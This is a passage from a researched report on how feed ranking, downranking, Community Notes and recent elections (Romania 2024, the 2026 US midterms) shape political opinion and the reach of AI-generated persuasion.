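Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on the party people identified with. Both tend to be stable over a few weeks, whereas many people have weaker opinions about a court case or a foreign leader. Stability doesn't fully explain this result, however, because another experiment did change affective polarization by moving certain hostile posts up or down in X's feed.

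The conservative shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely changed even though the ranked feed showed them more conservative posts, so exposure alone wasn't enough. The study was too small to establish differences between the parties with much confidence, but the pattern supports the argument that an audience's existing views limit how much the distribution of content can change opinions.

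### Why switching it off changes so little

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed and keep following them afterwards. Suppose someone who normally uses the chronological feed tries the ranked one, sees a post from an activist she has never heard of, and follows him. If she then goes back to the chronological feed, she will no longer see recommended posts from strangers, but all the activist's posts can appear there because she follows him.

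To test this, the researchers looked at the accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed.

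They then checked what the chronological feed would show each group. It contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such difference before the experiment, so using the ranked feed had also changed what people would see on the chronological one.

This explanation could also reconcile the results from X and Meta. Facebook and Instagram users had typically used a ranked feed for a long time before the 2020 experiment. If it had influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed, three months without it might not have undone either. The lack of an effect in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how those algorithms had affected people's views over the years. It does suggest that moving existing users to a chronological feed would not change their politics quickly.

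Studies in which people leave a platform also fit the explanation, because those people stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. People who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 found a fall in reported support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

The evidence for the explanation is incomplete. No participant in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they read.

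The ranked feed could also have changed people's opinions first, and the new opinions could then have led them to follow conservative activists. Or the opinions might last for a while without reinforcement, though that seems less likely over longer periods, given how much the effect of a single AI conversation faded within months in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A better test would give people the ranked feed for several weeks, return them all to the chronological feed, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half. If only the people who still followed those accounts kept their new opinions, the accounts would be responsible.

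### How far the results reach

An average shift of 0.12 SD is small for one person, but it came from real use of a feed over seven weeks. Unlike participants in most experiments on AI persuasion, these people could scroll past anything, although the researchers paid them to use a particular feed.

The result can't be applied to all of X's users, because switching the algorithm on had a measured effect only for participants who started on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the total. The participants were also active users, so the effect is probably smaller for people who seldom open the app.

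The result may not hold on other platforms either. Owners have different aims, and algorithms and audiences change. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought Twitter but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Huszár and colleagues had found an advantage for the right under the previous owners, so Musk's politics can't be the only cause. On a platform where ranking favoured both sides equally, opinions might move in both directions without changing the average.

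All these experiments also change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. Comparing the two kinds of feed can't measure what happens when politicians and activists learn what the algorithm promotes and write their posts accordingly, because that would affect people on both.

None of the experiments tested AI-generated content. Gauthier and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, not by whether a person or a model had written them. The result matters for AI-generated persuasion mainly because of the accounts people followed. If one version of the hospital story spreads widely, some of the people who see it will follow the account that posted it, and that account's later posts can then reach them even if those posts don't spread widely. A language model can keep such an account supplied with posts for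 months at little cost. It is still unknown whether people would follow an AI-run account as readily as they followed the activists on X, or how long such an account would last before the platform removed it.

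## What happens when harmful posts are ranked lower?

Downranking a post means placing it lower in the feed, so that fewer people see it, without removing it. When platforms or researchers have downranked misleading or hostile posts, engagement with those posts has usually fallen, but the people who wrote them have mostly kept posting. Readers' political attitudes have changed slightly or not at all.

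Reach, behaviour and attitudes need separate evidence because one can change without the others. If a platform halves the reach of each version of the hospital story and the group posts twice as many versions, total reach stays the same. Even if total reach falls, the residents who no longer see the story may be people it wouldn't have persuaded.

### Facebook's penalty for repeat sharers

Facebook has worked with outside fact-checkers since late 2016. When one of them rates a post false, Facebook shows the post to fewer people. Poynter (2018) reported that Facebook also reduced the distribution of pages that kept publishing false stories and stopped them from advertising. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) announced that the company would reduce the distribution of individual accounts too.

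Facebook says a false rating should cut a story's reach by 80%, according to *Debunked Fake News Still Being Shared Despite Facebook’s Promises* (White, 2018). That applies only to stories the fact-checkers review. Poynter looked at two sites known for false news, YourNewsWire and InfoWars, and found stories that nobody had flagged in Facebook's system and that users could still share freely.

*Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* provides the best outside measurement. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two false posts within 90 days made an account a repeat offender. The researchers used lists of fact-checked links to work out when websites and Facebook groups would have been repeat offenders, then compared engagement during those periods with other times. Engagement per article fell by a median of 41% for 275 websites on one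 list and 47% for 168 websites on another. Engagement per post fell by 31% for 138 groups, and by 16% for groups whose administrators had publicly complained about the penalty.

Facebook's 80% refers to the reach of a single flagged story, while these figures cover everything a repeat offender posts, so the two don't conflict. The researchers couldn't see views, and their lists of flagged links were incomplete, so they probably underestimated the effect. The penalty probably caused the drop among groups, because an earlier study found no such drop in 2019 and 2020, before Facebook applied the policy to groups.

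Total engagement with the groups showed no downward trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no such arrangement with fact-checkers. One reason may be that the penalty is temporary. A 45% cut that lasts three months lowers a year's engagement by only about 11%, which is hard to see in figures that vary for other reasons. Administrators could also cancel a strike by deleting the post after most of its audience had seen it.

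Like X's discount for an author's additional posts, the two-strike rule does little against a campaign that posts each version of a story from a different account. Each account gets at most one strike, even if fact-checkers find every version.

Facebook's separate policy against vaccine misinformation also reduced engagement with anti-vaccine content only temporarily, according to a study described in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress*. In anti-vaccine groups, engagement ended up higher than the researchers would have expected without the policy.

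### Corrections that arrive late

X relies more on Community Notes, which become visible only when contributors who have tended to disagree in the past agree that they are helpful. X doesn't automatically reduce the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Any fall in reach has to come from people's reactions, either directly or through their effect on the post's ranking.

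Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a post gets 46.1% fewer reposts after a Community Note appears than it would have without one, but only 11.6% fewer over its whole life. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with sharing after the note down by almost half and total retweets down by 16% to 21%.

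The difference comes from the delay:

reduction over the post's life = share of spread still to come × reduction after the note

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, puts the average delay before a note appears at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Reducing the remaining 20% of the spread by 46.1% lowers the total by 9.2%, close to Slaughter and colleagues' estimate. If the note appeared after half the spread, the same reduction would lower the total by 23%.

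Views fall much less than reposts, by 13.5% after the note appears and 5.5% over the post's life. A note that appeared after 80% of the hospital post's 29,400 views would prevent about 800 of the rest. It could still help the remaining viewers, because a note makes people less likely to believe the post.

Slaughter and colleagues found that only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note ended up with a visible one. If those posts had average audiences, notes reduced total views of all posts with proposed notes by only about 1% (16.9% × 5.5%). Unsurprisingly, then, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no detectable fall in engagement with misleading posts after the feature launched.

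For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before somebody writes the first note and another 7.2 hours of voting to approve it. An average noted post gets half of the reposts it receives in its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours, according to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024). AI could speed up the writing, but the voting alone takes longer than those 6.25 hours.

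Delays can be worse in a crisis. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of a sample of popular false claims got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*. At that pace, a false story about the mayor posted on the evening before the election would get a note only after people had voted.

### Do authors change their behaviour?

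A public correction might embarrass people into posting more carefully or annoy them into posting more. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 X accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared users whose posts had received a visible note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that X never displayed.

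After a first note, the number of posts fell by 0.1% relative to the comparison group, with a plausible range from a 2.7% decrease to a 2.6% increase. The number of misleading posts, as judged by a GPT model, didn't change significantly either. But the quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material posted 10.2% more after a correction, and there was weaker evidence that their misleading posts increased by 8.3%.

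Notes weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If the 10.2% figure is right, notes could increase the total reach of the worst accounts. Ten extra posts for every hundred might gain more views than one noted post loses from a 5.5% drop, unless that post was very popular.

Facebook's penalty didn't change behaviour much either. The groups that had complained about it posted a median of 14.4 times a day beforehand and 11.9 times afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Links to low-credibility sites made up 10% of their links in both periods. Emmanuel Vincent, who directs the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, told a conference that some people who share false claims by accident correct them, but that those who share them on a massive scale "really know what they are doing", Rappler reported.

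An operation that uses a language model has even less reason to change. It can replace restricted posts for about a cent each, although new accounts cost more.

### Facebook's experiments in 2020

Two more experiments from Meta's 2020 election project, which also tested the chronological feed, changed one part of the ranked feed for three months.

In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. Reshares make up about a quarter of what people see on Facebook, according to the R Street Institute. Without reshares, the volunteers saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Their political attitudes, including affective polarization, didn't change significantly.

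Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested downranking directly with 23,377 users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For half of them, Facebook downranked all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. It used the strongest setting that wouldn't leave some people's feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half.

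The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and found no effect on any of them. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more on all eight. They had enough data to detect a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.02 SD in their sample.

The experiment barely changed most people's exposure to harmful posts, because they saw few to begin with. Posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76% of views to 0.55%, or about 0.6 fewer views a day. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81%. The experiment shows that seeing fewer posts from one's own side doesn't reduce polarization within three months. It provides much weaker evidence about the effects of a rule aimed at the worst posts, particularly on the small group of people who see many of them.

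### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) selected posts by content instead of by author. They built a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed on X and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features, as about one in ten did.

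The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. Feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, which reduced their exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day from the participant's own political side. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

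Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with a range of 0.17 to 4.79. Both ranges come close to zero, so neither result is very secure alone, but each supports the other. Stanford University (2025) compares the two-degree improvement to about three years of change in the general American population.

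The effect on emotions was briefer. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when surveyed in their feed, but there was no significant difference in a survey after the experiment. Nobody followed the participants long enough to find out whether the warmer feelings lasted.

### Five ranking rules on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) made the first direct comparison of several ranking rules on several platforms. They ran a competition for ranking rules that might improve public life, chose three entries and added two rules of their own. They used a browser extension to apply the rules to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the five rules or to the platforms' normal ranking.

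Across all five rules, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other averaged about 40 degrees. It shrank by 1.5 degrees, though that figure alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues call this similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but the 2.1 degrees was a change in warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 came from people feeling cooler towards their own.

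| Rule | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015* | −0.025* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016* | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 | +0.36 |
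| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011* | −0.010* | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

Only one of the rules was designed to move harmful posts down. It did better than the version that only moved good posts up, which suggests the downranking helped. But the difference could be due to chance. Adding reliable news worked about as well without moving anything down on purpose.

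Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7% of an average of roughly 5.5 minutes) and by 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11% of roughly 1.8), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11% of roughly 3). People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly under the two rules that added news or stereotype-defying posts. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

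### Would a whole platform see more or less?

The effect might be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because participants saw the reordered feed for only a few minutes. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Someone who saw the reordered feed for three minutes on a computer could still see the normal one for an hour on their phone. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through the website, which may help explain their larger result after just a week.

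Too few feeds changed to give politicians a reason to post differently, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Stray and colleagues expect that, across a whole platform, changes in what politicians and other authors post would add to the effect. People who become less polarized may also share fewer hostile posts with their friends, which would add to it further.

But a campaign that notices its posts losing reach can also ask a language model to reword them until the platform's classifier no longer labels them hostile. No one had a reason to try this in either experiment, so both tested classifiers under unusually easy conditions.

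The choice of participants could also make the effects look larger than they would be across a platform. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and about 32% of what participants saw concerned politics or social issues, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020. Ranking hostile political posts lower can have little effect on people who rarely see them. In Stray and colleagues' study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the analysis includes only those who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. Dropout rates were similar for every rule, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but people who kept the extension for months may not be typical.

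Both experiments also relied on survey answers. Participants in the X experiment received $20 and knew that the researchers would alter their feeds, though not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Some might have guessed the purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so such guessing probably isn't the main explanation for the results. A more serious problem is that a two-degree change in reported warmth may not affect how anyone votes or treats a neighbour.

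### The costs of downranking

Any rule that picks out harmful posts will sometimes pick the wrong ones, and these mistakes make up a larger share of the demoted posts when harmful posts are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 posts are hostile, it demotes 90 hostile posts and 45 harmless ones, so a third of the demotions are mistakes. If only ten are hostile, it demotes nine hostile posts and about 50 harmless ones, so 85% are mistakes. Deceptive AI-generated political posts are probably closer to the second case in most people's feeds.

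While building their rules, Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts, and one for nuance because it mostly measured the length of a comment.

Someone has to decide what counts as harm, even if the classifier is perfectly accurate. One of Piccardi and colleagues' eight features is opposition to cooperation between parties, a position many people hold sincerely. Moral outrage is a normal reaction to real wrongdoing. If the mayor really were closing the hospital in secret, a rule that ranked outraged posts lower would push down the residents' protests along with the group's invented story.

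Platforms can avoid deciding which posts are harmful, but each alternative has a drawback. Community Notes leaves the decision to users who disagree with each other, so many notes on divisive subjects never appear. Li and Gao's threshold, which rewards replies over likes, requires no judgement about content but hardly affects false claims.

Downranking can also reduce engagement. In the published version of the X experiment, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on the site and liked fewer posts overall, ScienceBlog reports, although they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. An earlier version had reported no significant change. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, a small drop that could be due to chance but, if real, would matter to a company that earns money from users' attention.

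### A trial for AI-generated persuasion

None of these experiments targeted AI-generated persuasion. Meta's test of ranking heavy users of AI lower involved AI-generated content, but it measured how much people used the app, not what they believed. The rules on X, Facebook and Reddit would have moved a hostile post up or down whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A suitable trial would randomly assign a platform's users to three groups. The first would keep the normal ranking. For the second, the platform would rank AI-generated political posts lower. For the third, it would lower an equal number of political posts written by people, matched to the AI-generated ones for topic, tone and predicted engagement. If opinions changed equally in the second and third groups, the effect would depend on the posts' reach, regardless of whether AI wrote them, and the platform could rank by content without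 detecting AI. A larger change in the second group would mean that AI-generated posts were more persuasive than similar human ones.

The surveys should ask about both general attitudes and particular claims, such as whether the mayor plans to close the hospital. They should continue for several months, since the effects of AI persuasion fade. To find out how campaigns respond, the platform could apply the new ranking to everyone in half of a set of cities and check whether accounts that target those cities start to post more or reword their posts.

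The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. An effect of 0.03 SD, about what Stray and colleagues found, requires roughly 17,400 people per group. Removing a rarer kind of post would probably have a smaller effect, and 0.01 SD requires 157,000. Surveying everyone before the trial as well as after it would reduce these numbers, perhaps by more than half.

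Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or at least $43 for each person in their analysis. At that price, recruiting three groups of 157,000 people would cost about $20 million. They also nearly exhausted the market for survey participants for several weeks. A platform could change the feeds without asking anyone to install an extension, and would pay only for the surveys.

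## What did the elections from 2024 to 2026 show?

Nobody has run a trial like that, so the best non-experimental evidence comes from elections. AI-generated fakes were rarer in 2024 than forecasters had feared. The online campaign that most disrupted an election that year was in Romania, and it owed much more to how its videos spread than to AI. By the US midterms of November 2026, AI-generated advertising had become common, but campaigns paid to reach most of its known audience, and there is no good evidence yet that it changed the result of any race.

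### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying them. Many experts expected that year's US presidential race to be the first "AI election", according to Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024).

Similar warnings had come before. OpenAI held back the most capable versions of its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because people might use them to produce misinformation, and news outlets predicted a flood of it when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan trace the worry to 1912, when a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

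### How many fakes did people find?

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide.

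The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content around the British, French and European Parliament elections. According to VICE (2024), the institute's report found almost no evidence that AI affected the results.

The News Literacy Project, an American education organisation, collected more than 1,000 false claims of every kind about the US election, and only about 6% involved generative AI. "Cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speech or an old picture with a new caption, were seven times as common. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1.

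Meta reported the lowest figure, saying that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

| Count | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Known uses of AI in elections worldwide | 78 uses, 39 of them deceptive |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI content around three European votes | 27 items |
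| News Literacy Project | False claims about the US election | About 6% involved AI |
| Meta | Everything its fact-checkers rated | Under 1% was political AI content |

The last two percentages are not directly comparable, because Meta's is a share of all the misinformation rated, including health and celebrity hoaxes. If a fifth of those ratings had concerned politics, AI could have accounted for almost 5% of the political ones, close to the News Literacy Project's figure.

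Sorting cases by whether they deceive also leaves out a lot of persuasion. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used AI to show Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Few viewers can have thought he was alive. NPR (2024) notes that Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, won the presidency soon afterwards with Golkar's support. Prabowo also used AI-generated cartoon avatars to soften his image as a former general accused of human rights abuses. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that drawing such avatars by hand would have cost a presidential campaign very little, so here too AI may have made no difference to what voters saw.

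### Why were there so few?

One explanation is that safeguards worked. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections, Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and OpenAI's and Meta's image generators blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that these efforts mattered. But reporters at PolitiFact, the fact-checking site where Tuquero works, easily got Meta's tool to produce images that would have supported one of the year's main false stories.

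Campaigns were also cautious. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) draws on interviews with seven political campaigns and 23 companies that sold them technology. Internal polls had shown campaigns that voters were nervous about AI. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public could never find out. Daepp and colleagues found the same fear of reputational damage in India.

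Kapoor and Narayanan give a third explanation, that people who wanted to deceive voters didn't need AI. The high number of cheap fakes supports this, but we would also expect many cheap fakes if safeguards had worked and people had turned to false captions instead. In that case, the safeguards would have reduced the number of AI fakes, but not necessarily the number of people who saw something false.

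Foreign operations also relied mostly on older methods. In September 2024 the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center said that AI had not revolutionised these operations, and that foreign actors would still have to evade detection and get the content to the right people. Storm-1516, the Russian operation that spread invented stories about Zelenskyy, hired an actor to say on video that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

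### A phone call and a rumour

The best-known deepfake of 2024 reached voters by phone rather than through a feed. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, thousands of residents got a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A street magician working for a political consultant had made the recording in 20 minutes at a cost of $1. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within weeks and later fined the consultant $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

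The consultant could pay to have a machine dial a list of numbers, so he didn't need anyone to like or share the recording. Making the call cost almost nothing, but hiring a human impersonator would also have been cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan note that rules against such calls already existed. Nobody has measured how many people stayed at home because of the call. Biden won the primary easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name.

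The false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets did not need AI to spread. It began as a local rumour on Facebook. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, repeated it, and Donald Trump told it to about 67 million television viewers in the debate of 10 September. AI-generated pictures of cats and ducks then became common on social media. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Tuquero that AI did not drive the story's spread. The pictures may have kept people talking about the story for longer, but they came after it had reached most of its audience.

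Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, told Tuquero that AI also seemed to matter little because accounts with large followings used it less. His study of images from the 2024 campaign found that AI-generated ones spread less than traditional memes. In the later results from X, by contrast, AI-generated posts did slightly better than other misleading posts. Chang's comparison with popular memes was a harder test, and the tools were also newer then.

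### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who ran without a party, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote, although most polls had put him below 10%. He declared spending nothing on his campaign. Much of his support had built up on TikTok, which has about 9 million users in Romania. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, when some Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

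The court acted shortly after President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents describing three ways Georgescu's supporters had gained reach.

The best-established method is payment. According to figures that TikTok gave the authorities, one user sent gifts worth $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu on the app. TikTok doesn't allow political advertisements, but viewers can buy virtual gifts that recipients turn into money, so this was a way to pay for promotion without buying an advertisement.

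Georgescu's supporters also took over another campaign. An agency had paid more than 100 influencers to describe the ideal president without naming anyone, and accounts then named Georgescu in a few thousand unpaid comments. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party running against him, had paid for the videos. The party confirmed that it had commissioned a campaign but denied intending to help him.

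The most serious claim in the documents is that about 25,000 TikTok accounts, given instructions through the messaging app Telegram, became very active in a coordinated way in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of the accounts dated from 2016 and had hardly posted before those two weeks. Early reactions strongly affect TikTok's ranking, so a large group that watches, likes and comments at once could win a video a bigger audience without having to produce good videos or many of them.

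Romanian officials also accused TikTok of helping Georgescu by not marking his videos as election material, and so not limiting their spread as it did for other candidates. TikTok denied treating him differently. Before the planned runoff, the campaign group Global Witness set up a few new accounts that followed both remaining candidates, and TikTok showed those accounts far more videos in favour of Georgescu than of his opponent. His supporters' activity or viewers' habits could explain the difference, as they could the partisan gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found on TikTok.

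AI-generated content played only a small part in this. The court's ruling mentions the improper use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the declassified documents are about accounts, payments and influencers. Most of the clips that spread showed Georgescu himself speaking, running or riding a horse. A language model may have written some of the comments, but short comments that repeat a candidate's name are also easy to copy and paste.

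### What remains disputed about Romania

The size of the network is still in doubt. TikTok reported removing fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and other Romanian politicians. But it told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that a US House committee published in February 2026. It is also unclear who ran the network. The Romanian documents compared the methods to earlier Russian operations without offering public proof that Russia had run this one. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned against annulling elections based only on classified intelligence.

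The largest unknown is how many votes the TikTok campaign moved. If it was responsible for all of the candidate's vote share above 10%, it won about 1.2 million of the 9.2 million votes. At the higher rate of persuasion from Chen and colleagues' study, 0.007 per view, that would take about 170 million views, or 19 for each Romanian TikTok user. This is quite possible, since the regular users in *SILC* watched 332 videos a day. At the lower rate of 0.0005, it would take 2.4 billion views, or about nine a day for every user for a month. Both rates measure changes of mind about a policy, which may be easier or harder to achieve than persuading someone to choose an unfamiliar candidate. The polls may also have missed many people who already supported him.

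The repeat election is some evidence that demand mattered. The authorities barred Georgescu from running, and in May 2025 another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round. The two men together had won about 37% in November 2024. So the nationalist vote persisted without Georgescu's TikTok campaign, although anger at the annulment probably increased it. Simion lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

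The TikTok campaign may therefore have done more to direct existing nationalist voters to one candidate than to create new ones. That can still decide a crowded race. Georgescu needed only second place to reach the runoff, and fewer than 3,000 votes separated second from third. Because ordinary videos reached an unusually large audience, Romania is strong evidence that distribution mattered more than how the videos were made, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than existing demand for a nationalist candidate. The European Commission's investigation of TikTok, opened that December, concerns what the company should have done about the risk.

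### Fakes in the elections of 2025

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook, in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ, showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Meta removed it, and Connolly won with about 63% of the vote. Like the New Hampshire call, the bulletin aimed to stop people from voting for a candidate by making a false claim they could quickly check. Connolly's campaign and Irish newsrooms also had good reason to correct it.

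The same month, Dutch journalists found that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom ran a Facebook page that posted AI-generated pictures of Frans Timmermans, who led the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologised. Timmermans' alliance lost seats, and he resigned. There is no evidence that the pictures contributed to this, and the deepfake of Connolly may have had an effect even though she won.

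Campaigns that acted under their own names were still cautious. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-generated video of criminals praising his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and soon deleted it.

### The midterms of 2026

A few months later, that caution had largely disappeared, at least among Republicans. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the party's Senate campaign committee had already made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats, including one in the style of a video game. Republicans told Axios that such ads were cheaper and easier to make, and the White House had set an example with its AI-generated posts. Cheap tools had also existed in 2024, so part of the change was that using them had become more acceptable.

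The most careful count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising on television, streaming services and websites. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group looked for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed up reports in the news and from the tracking company AdImpact, and had its staff watch for signs of AI. It then added up what each sponsor had paid to run the ads. The May figures come partly from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

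| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

The same group had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the entire 2024 campaign. By the end of the 2026 midterms, the total had reached $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the ads came from groups on the Republican side.

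AI-generated ads are still a small part of American political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all ads at more than $7 billion by late October, so ads identified as AI-generated accounted for less than 3% of the total.

The rise in undisclosed ads may be partly due to how the researchers found them. Ads with a disclaimer are easy to find, but those without one are found only if they look artificial or attract a reporter's attention. As the researchers got better at spotting AI, they would have found more undisclosed ads even if sponsors' habits had stayed the same. This also suggests that the true undisclosed share was above 70%, because the ads nobody recognised as AI almost certainly lacked a disclaimer.

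"Made with AI" also covers very different uses. Rogelberg notes that some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. Ken Paxton's campaign for the Senate in Texas used AI to show his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave.

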